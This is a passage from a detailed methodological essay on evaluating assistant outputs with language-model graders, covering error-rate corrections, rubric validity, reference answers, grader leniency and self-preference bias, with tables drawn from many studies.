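The same grader is still very useful for finding transcripts to read. Someone who reads the 590 it flags will find 95 of the 100 false promises, and the false alarms don't lead to a wrong conclusion because the reader decides which cases are real.

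The team doesn't need to know the error rates for this. Whenever q0 + q1 is above 1, the flagged transcripts contain a higher share of real cases than the full set does. The size of the difference depends on the error rates, and the reader will learn it after reading a few dozen transcripts.

### What assumed bounds would imply

Solving the equation for the true rate gives θ = (raw score + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. To use it, the team needs q0 and q1, which it would normally estimate from human ratings. Without ratings, it could assume a range for each error rate and work out which true rates are possible.

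The economist Filip Obradović gives the formula in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022). The lowest possible true rate comes from the highest q1 and the lowest q0, and the highest comes from the lowest q1 and the highest q0. For the support team's two versions, three sets of assumptions give these results:

| Assumed q1 | Assumed q0 | True rate of A (scored 82%) | True rate of B (scored 85%) |
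|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 72% to 90% | 78% to 94% |
| 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 76% to 84% | 81% to 88% |
| 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 32% to 84% | 45% to 88% |

If the company has promised that at least 80% of answers are correct, only the second row shows whether it has kept that promise, and only for B. Even that requires many grades, because with 1,000 answers, random error would lower the bottom of B's range to about 77%.

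The ranges for A and B also overlap in every row. B is certainly better if the error rates are the same for both versions, but A may be better if the rates can differ between versions, even within the narrow ranges of the second row. A team that wants to rank versions therefore gains more from evidence that the error rates are the same for both than from a rough idea of their size.

Jain and colleagues found specificities as low as the one in the third row. Most of their 14 graders had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, at 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%. The graders' overall accuracy looked high because people judged only about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Reviewing feedback on code is a hard grading task and newer models may do better, but a team that assumed a specificity of at least 65% would have overestimated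 it for all 14 graders, and by more than 40 percentage points for most of them.

So the ranges need a justification, and the best one is a set of human ratings of the same grader's verdicts, under the same rubric, on similar outputs from a similar system. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) set their ranges from human labels and describe choosing them as the biggest challenge of their method. Ranges that are too narrow bias the estimate, and ones that are too wide add little.

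Obradović discusses what could justify such ranges for medical tests. One possibility is the test's performance on samples prepared in a laboratory. The equivalent for a grader would be its performance on answers with planted mistakes. Such results can overstate accuracy. PCR tests for COVID-19 almost never miss the virus in a prepared sample, but they catch only about 90% of infected patients because the swab sometimes picks up no virus. A grader might likewise catch planted mistakes but miss the subtler ones that a real system makes. Experience could also justify a range. The support team learns the truth about some answers when customers complain, although customers don't notice every mistake.

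Agreement with a stronger grader is a weaker justification, because the stronger grader makes mistakes too. Obradović reanalysed a trial that compared a rapid COVID-19 test with PCR. If PCR were perfect, the rapid test would have missed 15.4% of infections. Because PCR also misses infections, the true figure was between 20% and 23.9%.

Stoye adds that the team should make assumptions about q0 and q1, not about the share of the grader's verdicts that are right. That share depends on the true rate, so assuming a value for it partly assumes the answer. In his example, assuming that between 10% and 40% of negative COVID-19 tests are wrong implies that at least 10% of the people tested are infected, even if every test comes back negative.

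The scores can also rule out some assumptions about the grader's accuracy. As Obradović points out, the raw score must lie between the false positive rate, 1 − q0, and the sensitivity, q1. If a grader that beats chance flags 5.9% of transcripts, its specificity must be at least 94.1%. Even if we assume that specificity is between 94.1% and 99% and sensitivity is between 80% and 100%, the true rate of the behaviour could be anywhere from zero to 6.2%.

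Ranges that everyone would accept are often too wide to be useful. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used only weak assumptions and estimated that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had been infected by April 6, 2020. Most people hadn't been tested, a problem the support team doesn't have because it can grade every answer. But a team with no evidence about its grader should still expect a similarly wide range.

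### What each use requires

These are the assumptions behind each use of unlabelled pass-or-fail grades, given enough answers.

| Use | Assumption about the grader | What the team can then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to read | q0 + q1 is above 1 | Flagged outputs contain a higher share of real cases than a random sample |
| Ranking versions | q0 + q1 is above 1, and both rates are the same for every version | Which version is better, and the smallest possible true gap |
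| Tracking one system | q0 + q1 is above 1, and both rates stay the same over time | Whether the system improved, and which changes were larger |
| Stating a level | q0 and q1 are known, or lie within ranges that the team can justify | The true rate, or a range that contains it |

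## Whether the rubric describes what people want

Suppose the support team had written a shorter rubric, under which an answer passes if it is polite and complete. A customer notices a double charge and asks for a refund. The assistant apologises, explains how to contact technical support, lists the details to include and says when to expect a reply. But the billing department handles refunds, so the customer waits two days and then has to start again. The grader applies the rubric correctly when it passes this answer, because the answer is polite and gives every step for contacting technical support.

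A score has construct validity if it measures what people want it to measure. Here, people want it to measure whether the answer solves the customer's problem, but the rubric covers only part of that. Chehbouni and colleagues ask evaluators to write down the concept they want to measure, the criteria they use to measure it, and the limitations of those criteria. Evaluators who invent new criteria should also explain how they validated them.

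Professional evaluations can have this fault too. Anthropic reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found several tasks whose instructions were to reach a stated score but whose grading required exceeding it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

If staff reject an answer that the grader passed, either the rubric left something out or the grader misapplied it. Staff can find out which by judging the same answers twice, first by their own standards and then strictly by the rubric. Differences between their two sets of verdicts come from the rubric, while differences between their rubric verdicts and the grader's come from the grader. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey of automated marking in law, also recommends validating a rubric separately from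 its application.

### People revise their criteria as they grade

The best-known evidence that people can't fully specify a rubric in advance comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study in which nine practitioners with experience building products on language models built an evaluation. GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced the outputs by picking out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describing each name in a sentence. GPT-4 suggested pass-or-fail criteria, which the participants could edit, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad. The researchers' software then searched for automated checks that matched those marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

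Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

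Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people, most of whom were working on a task the researchers had chosen. Support staff who have handled refunds for years might revise their criteria less. The researchers doubt that participants would have settled on final criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, but the study didn't test this. Shankar, the lead author, also teaches with Husain, so the study isn't independent support for their advice. The models in the study are long out of date, though that matters less for a finding about people.

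*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) found that domain experts changed their criteria after reading outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each wrote criteria for three requests, then read three outputs per request and refined or added to the criteria. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before they read outputs, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an output had recommended them.

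But the experts had already written many of their specialist requirements, such as limits on added sugar, before they saw any output. Some of the later criteria just described what the outputs contained. One dietitian, for example, read an output that began by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, then added that answers should do this. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether some drift is overfitting to the outputs. Some additions may also have come simply from having a second try, since everyone was asked to revise their list and no group did so without seeing outputs.

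It seems best for an expert to list the essential requirements before reading any outputs, revise the list after reading some, and keep both versions. The team can then check whether each change fixes an omission or merely follows what the model tends to write.

People's verdicts can change over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers from their own conversations with language models over two weeks. Some revised their ratings after running the code or trying the recipe that a model had given them. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that people's standards for judging AI-generated research ideas shifted between two waves of ratings. A rubric that matches the first wave may therefore need revising by the second.

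Newer work mostly builds on criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool designed on the premise that scoring criteria should come from the outputs.

### What writing the rubric early can reveal

A team that writes a rubric before reading any outputs is partly guessing what can go wrong, and agreement between graders can't test that guess. Suppose 100 of version A's 1,000 answers politely give full instructions for reaching the wrong department. Three graders that apply the rubric "polite and complete" perfectly will agree on every answer, with a kappa of 1, and all three will wrongly pass those 100. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that when models also grade other models' grading, the results can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement.

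Advocates of grading with a model first can still argue that writing and running a rubric early exposes vague requirements sooner, and the 2024 study offers some support. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, although they usually removed some and added one or two of their own. But one participant who hadn't graded outputs first later said the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

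Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it applies the same standard to rubrics. In the 2024 study, a rule against hashtags did not meet this standard. One participant wanted the model to ignore Nike if a tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while another wanted the model to list Nike without the hash symbol. Both got the same automated check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades. This ambiguity is easy to miss in the rule's wording, but somebody who reads the results of an early run can notice it when an output lists Nike.

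The rubric "polite and complete" could meet the standard and still be wrong. Two staff members who apply it literally may both pass the answer that sends the customer to technical support, but both will say no if asked whether they would send that answer to a customer. The experts should therefore give their verdicts before they see the rubric. If their verdicts match each other but not the result of applying the rubric, the rubric needs changing.

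This check can find a common fault with few answers. If 10% of answers send customers to the wrong department, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%, so the team could easily miss the omission.

A rubric can also fail good answers that its author didn't foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer. The airline might object, so whoever writes the rubric has to decide whose interests count.

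### Rubrics written by experts and by models

A team that doesn't want to write its own rubric can ask a model for one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were known. Each grader chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with a human-written one. These are the shares of pairs on which four of the graders matched the human preference:

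| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The researchers also had two people judge 100 of the pairs. These judges matched the known preference 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 83% and 54%. Using Gemini's rubrics instead of human-written ones therefore lowered agreement by about 30 points, compared with less than ten for using Gemini as the judge instead of a person.

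One request in the test was for the savings on "120000 for 30 year", with no interest rate given. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing information and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary outputs. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Their graders also predate today's strongest models. But generating more rubrics didn't help the models they tested. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many of its own rubrics it sampled, but two human-written criteria per request raised it to 75%.

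The human-written rubrics are also evidence that people don't have to read outputs before writing a rubric, because their writers saw only the requests. However, two people drafted each rubric independently, a senior reviewer merged the drafts, and each rubric covered a single request. The support team's one rubric has to cover 1,000 different questions, so it can't be nearly as specific.

A model-written rubric may still be good enough for ranking. *PanCanBench* (2026) compared 22 models on questions about pancreatic cancer. The average score was 17.9 points higher with model-written rubrics than with human-curated ones, but 18 of the 22 models moved by no more than one place in the ranking. A ranking might be less reliable if one of the versions being compared were especially prone to a fault that the rubric omits.

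In finance, rubrics written by models often include the right topic but leave out the right answer. An expert's criterion might require a report to state a particular revenue figure, while a model's might only require it to discuss revenue. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that rubrics generated directly by a model matched between 33% and 46% of expert criteria, including the expected value, on three sets of tasks. A method guided by experts matched between 41% and 81%. One method covered more of the experts' topics than the expert-guided one did, but its rankings of the answers differed most from the experts' on all three sets.

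Model-written health rubrics have a similar weakness. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that they lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones, and that showing the model examples from similar questions helped. But a difference from an expert's rubric isn't always a mistake. The legal survey recommends treating the expert's marking sheet as a reference rather than the only right answer, and classifying each difference before counting it as an error. It also notes that the model wasn't given a reference solution in the comparisons where generated rubrics fell short. In essay scoring, rubrics refined against human-scored answers have matched detailed human-written ones.

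### Facts and formats, safety and empathy

Premise 1 is easiest to meet when the rubric can state the whole requirement. Criteria such as "says that refunds take five working days" and "contains no more than 100 words" leave little to interpretation, and a support manager can check the first against the company's policy.

Safety is harder because someone has to decide what a good answer is. On the safety pairs in RubricBench, graders using model-written rubrics matched the human preference 25% to 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. With human-written rubrics, they matched it 89% to 95% of the time. In one case, a user asked for explicit content about a real person. The human-written rubric required a refusal, while the model-written one checked whether the answer included the requested details.

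The instructions for writing the rubrics may explain part of this. One prompt told the model to write a checklist for whether an answer follows every directive in the request, which favours answers that comply. But methods with other prompts did about as badly. A request doesn't contain a company's policy on what to refuse, so the team should give that policy to the person or model that writes the rubric.

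Mental-health support raises the same problem, and a single agreement figure can hide it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of 21 dimensions of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less than large disagreements. A model could therefore be a good substitute for an expert on one dimension of empathy and nearly useless on another.

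Kim also points out that high agreement doesn't show that a grader and people are rating the same quality. Suppose a grader rewards only length, and the better replies in a sample happen to be longer. It will agree with the therapists who rated that sample, but it will also approve a new version that gives harmful advice at length.

Experts may disagree about what counts as supportive, so the team needs to decide whose judgement the rubric should reflect. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* suggests a psychologist for a mental-health assistant. The team can then draw the rubric's criteria from the psychologist's written critiques of real conversations.

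## How well graders tell right from wrong without a reference answer

A good rubric is little use if the grader can't tell which answers meet it. Under the support team's rubric, a correct answer gives all the steps in the company's policy, so a grader that doesn't know the policy has to guess from how the answer reads. Premise 2 is that the grader still passes good answers more often than bad ones (q1 > 1 − q0). Cohen's kappa is above zero exactly when this is true, so published kappas test the premise. The size of the difference between the two pass rates also matters, because a grader that only just beats chance needs a huge number of answers to rank two versions.

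### Early agreement figures measured preference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that strong graders agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time, a result that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites as background. In a preference test, people pick the answer they like better, which they can do without checking whether either answer is true.

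Suppose a customer asks how to cancel a subscription. Answer A gives clear, numbered steps for a menu that the company removed last year. Answer B gives the right steps in one clumsy paragraph. Someone who doesn't work for the company would probably choose A, and so might the grader, in which case they would agree on the wrong answer.

Later tests looked at correctness separately. Krumdick and colleagues cite work by Feuer and colleagues (2025) in which graders often ignored correctness when they judged overall quality. JudgeBench, a test from 2024, used difficult pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) reports that many graders considered strong at the time did only slightly better than chance on JudgeBench.

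### Questions the grader can't answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grader can judge answers to questions that it would get wrong. Financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions with full worked answers. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chat test with reference answers written by GPT-4. They corrected 15 of those 40 reference answers, which were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

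Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people judged each of the 1,200 responses with a human-written reference in front of them, and failed a response if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear human verdict. Five of the models then graded the responses. Because those models had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions that each grader had got right from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas between the graders and the people when the graders judged one response at a time:

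| Grader | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
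| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every grader was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on the questions it had itself got wrong. Even GPT-4o, the best of them, answered only 68% of the BFF-Bench questions correctly, so these questions are a large share of the test for every grader.

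GPT-4o's kappa on the same responses rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it had a human-written reference, so the mix of right and wrong answers can't be the main cause of the low kappa. That mix also affects kappa, though, and hard questions get more wrong answers.

A good reference mattered more than a strong grader. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B could agree with people more closely than GPT-4o did without them, even though Qwen is a small model that answered only 46% of the BFF-Bench questions correctly. GPT-4o's own answers were a poor substitute for human-written ones. When it compared two responses directly on questions it had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference lowered its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.30 to 0.16.

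The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders had an overall kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that teams at least check their references, which should take less work than writing them.

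All five graders in the study date from 2024. Today's models could answer more of these questions, so they would probably grade answers to them better without a reference. But the systems that teams evaluate have improved too, and people now ask them harder questions.

### How agreement hides a lenient grader

Most graders pass an answer when they can't tell whether it is right, as most did in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback. To judge the feedback, a grader had to work out what the student intended, what the program did, and whether the suggested fix would work. People had rated 5,973 pieces of feedback from six models and found 453 invalid. Of these, 362 made an incorrect suggestion and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

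Percentage agreement can hide this kind of leniency. The table below compares a grader with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, similar to most graders in that study, with one that passes everything.

| True rate | Raw score | Lenient grader agrees with people | Passing everything agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.5% | 60.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 91.8% | 81.8% | 80% |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 92.5% |

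At a true rate of 80%, the lenient grader agrees with people about 82% of the time. That is about as high as the early figures for chat, but less than two points better than passing everything. The last row has roughly the study's mix of valid and invalid feedback, and there the grader agrees with people less often than one that never reads the feedback.

This grader satisfies premise 2, because it passes 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones. If the support team used it on 1,000 answers, of which 800 were correct, it would flag 82 answers, 50 of them wrong and 32 correct. It would pass the other 150 wrong answers.

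The grader would be poor at ranking versions because its raw scores are so close together. Two versions with true rates of 70% and 80% would get raw scores only 2.1 points apart. Even if the grader treated both versions alike, detecting that difference would take about ten times as many answers as it would with perfect grades.

### Current graders on a grammar test

Newer models can have the same weakness. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label marking which is acceptable. Researchers use these pairs to test language models, so they need to find the mislabeled ones.

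One pair contrasts "James is pleasant to flee from" with "James is apt to flee from". The first is labeled acceptable, but only half of the people asked chose it. Tang and Qu count a label as unsupported if at most half of the people chose the intended sentence, which was the case for 19 of the 348 English pairs.

When the models chose the better sentence in each pair, they matched the majority of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of the English pairs, compared with 86.9% for one person. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while one person caught 47%. Accepting every label would have matched the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs, so the models' high agreement is almost no evidence that they can find unsupported labels.

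One person also raised many more false alarms than the models did. Only 16% of one person's objections to the English labels were right, compared with 21% to 36% of the models'. The English set had only 19 unsupported labels, so all these figures are rough. The gap was much smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the models caught 38% to 46% of the 112 unsupported labels and one person caught 50%.

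Asking the models to rate each sentence separately from 1 to 5 made them less lenient. They caught 38% to 52% of the unsupported English labels and 68% to 75% of the French ones, but they also rejected many more good labels.

The mistakes weren't random either. Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on the pairs whose labels people supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs rejected based on Gemini's ratings than on the accepted ones. Filtering the test by Gemini's ratings would therefore remove good questions that models find hard. This filtering raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points on average but barely changed their order.

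Longer scales don't prevent leniency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 graders, three trained specifically for grading, rate responses to 5,000 prompts without references. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation. The ratings also changed between runs.

### What a reference answer changes

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports experiments in three languages in which graders without a reference passed too many incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some set-ups, though the usual effect may be much smaller. Kranti and Vajjala checked some of these reversals against human ratings, which generally agreed with the new verdicts.

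Giving the grader the relevant facts can achieve much of the improvement that a reference answer gives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared the two on 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the knowledge needed to check the answer, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it. For the support team, the knowledge would be the company's policy document, which it already has. If the result carried over, pasting the policy into the grader's prompt would give about three quarters of the benefit of writing references.

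The most favourable results come from graders with references. Han and colleagues tested 54 graders on 1,994 answers to questions about texts, technical problems and company documents. Three experts and the graders each compared every answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.80. Twenty-seven of the graders met the study's criterion for human-level agreement.

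Model strength made little difference. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.81, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.77. Comparing an answer with a reference seems to take less ability than working out the answer. Every grader had a reference answer, so the test is weak evidence of how well models grade without one.

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave graders information that the system under test didn't have, such as a solution or guidelines for the specific problem. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro with this information matched the average score from five people more closely than individual people did. The information helped Gemini 1.5 Pro most on the hard questions. It also improved people's grading, but by less.

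On Olympiad maths problems, the graders came close to human experts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with this kind of help can grade a stronger one. An older paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), also found that models given a reference could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

### When a reference causes mistakes

A reference can make a grader too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o on legal questions with official answers. People judged 72% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while the grader passed 62%. The grader wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, which gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. Some of the answers it wrongly failed were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. It therefore underestimated GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points, whereas Jain and colleagues' lenient graders would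 overestimate a system's accuracy.

References work less well when there are many good answers. In another experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, graders looked for errors in 310 summaries. A grader given a reference summary rejected more correct sentences, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods. The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers.

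Translation has the same difficulty, since a sentence can have many good translations. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited translations from Pali using several reference translations, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview grade 300 items. Their verdicts matched the author's on 77% to 83% of the items, but they caught only 33% to 64% of the translations with errors. The published figures imply that 73 of the 300 had an error, so a grader that passed everything would have matched the author on 76%. The models caught more of the major errors, 53% to 73%. When they voted together, they mistook many minor errors for legitimate variation. One person supplied all the labels, so some of these disagreements may be matters of taste.

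A grader may also disregard its reference. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with incorrect ones and found that grades became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the grader had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues also saw graders disregard incorrect references. The graders were right about the facts in those cases, but a grader might also disregard a correct reference that describes an unusual company policy. If most companies pay refunds within five days and this one takes fourteen, the grader might pass an answer that says five. The support team could test for this by planting a few such answers and checking that the grader rejects them.

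### Grading from a rubric alone

Graders can still produce good results without reference answers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested graders that had rubrics but no reference answers. The graders scored persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task, and responses to requests for harmful content. The researchers measured the average distance between each grader's scores and experts' scores, as a share of the scoring scale.

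Putting the whole rubric in one prompt worked best, reducing error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, as did two methods that rewrote the prompt automatically. In a small pilot on the essays and one of the biology sets, GPT-4.1 was in some cases at least as accurate as people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

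That is good evidence for using a grader instead of untrained raters, as Dev and colleagues recommend, but weaker evidence that the grader can identify correct biology answers, since people without the training may not be able to either. Average error can also hide leniency, as percentage agreement can. If experts give most essays four out of five, a grader that gives every essay a four will have a small average error.

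A detailed rubric can also partly replace a reference answer. If a biology rubric lists the steps that a sound protocol must include, the grader only has to look for them. The guidelines that Zhou and colleagues gave their graders served this purpose, as did the human-written rubrics that raised agreement so much in RubricBench.

### Which tasks suit a grader without references

Graders do best when the prompt contains the right answer, as a reference, a detailed rubric or a document, which explains much of the difference between these studies. Otherwise, they have to work out the answer themselves, and their verdicts are unreliable on questions they would get wrong. For the grammar pairs, the standard is what people find acceptable, and even current models are poor at detecting when people reject the official answer.

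Good agreement between a grader and people on one task is weak evidence of good agreement on another. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) compared graders with people on more than 70,000 items from many sources. The graders agreed well with people on some tasks, such as judging whether a response followed instructions, but their performance varied both between tasks and within them. GPT-4o was among the best graders at the time, and large open models were not far behind. The researchers recommend checking a grader against human ratings for the particular task before using it.

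The support team's questions also vary in what a grader needs to check the answers. A grader with the policy document can check the steps in an answer to "How do I cancel my subscription?" But the answer to "Why was I charged twice?" depends on the customer's account, so the grader also needs the account record. Without it, the grader can judge only whether the explanation sounds plausible, and a wrong explanation may sound as plausible as the right one.

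References would help with both questions, but at an hour each, as for BFF-Bench, writing 1,000 of them would take one person about six months. The team's references should take less time, because most support questions are simpler than accounting problems and checking a model's draft should be faster than writing from scratch. The team can also reuse each reference to grade A, B and every later version, whereas a human rating covers only one answer. But the team would have to update the references whenever the policy changed, because a wrong reference was worse than none on BFF-Bench and MT-Bench questions.

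## Whether the grader's errors favour one system over another

A grader that easily beats chance can still rank two systems in the wrong order if premise 3 is false, meaning that the grader's errors favour one system over the other. This can happen if the grader gives higher scores to text from its own model, if it rewards length or style, or if one system makes its mistakes on questions that the grader can't answer either.

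### Preference for the grader's own model

A grader shows self-preference if it scores its own model's outputs above others that are equally good. The best-known early demonstration is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often distinguish their own text from text written by other models or people. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose or fell accordingly. Those models have since been superseded, and later work has mostly examined how much of the effect is real.

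A strong model may score its own answers highly because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the gap between a grader's scores for its own answers and separate "gold" judgements of the same answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, address the problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) note in *Play Favorites* that graders and people may also use a rating scale differently. A grader that scores every system too generously will look biased towards itself if researchers compare human scores only with the scores it gives its own answers.

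That problem affects the clearest medical result. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models (GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-4B) answer 3,800 questions, and ten physicians judged the answers. The same five models and four others then graded them. Four of the five passed their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than graders from other model families did, while Qwen3-4B passed its own 4.4 points less often. Five of six comparisons between models of the same family also showed a preference, of 4.0 to 11.5 points. But the baseline was the other graders' verdicts, not the physicians', so a grader that was lenient towards every model would have produced the same result. None of the five models is among today's strongest.

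Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* If a grader picks its own wrong answer over a right one, it may be favouring itself, or it may just be unable to tell which is right. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. On a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 42%, so 23 points were real self-preference. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern with news summaries, giving its own weaker summaries 49% and other models' weaker ones about 67%.

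Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. The control removed nearly all of the effect on a maths test but only about two thirds of it on a test of truthfulness. All the graders date from 2025 or earlier.

Some work with newer graders also finds little self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no statistically significant self-preference across ten graders after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its scores for its own work and for others', but nearly every other grader also ranked its work among the best. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet checkable instructions and found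 little or no self-preference.

The results differ for open-ended chat, where taste matters more. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that graders prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* had five current graders judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine 2025 models, with the models' names hidden. The table below gives the percentage-point difference between how often each grader and the human voters favoured three companies' models, counting a tie as half a win.

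| Grader | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
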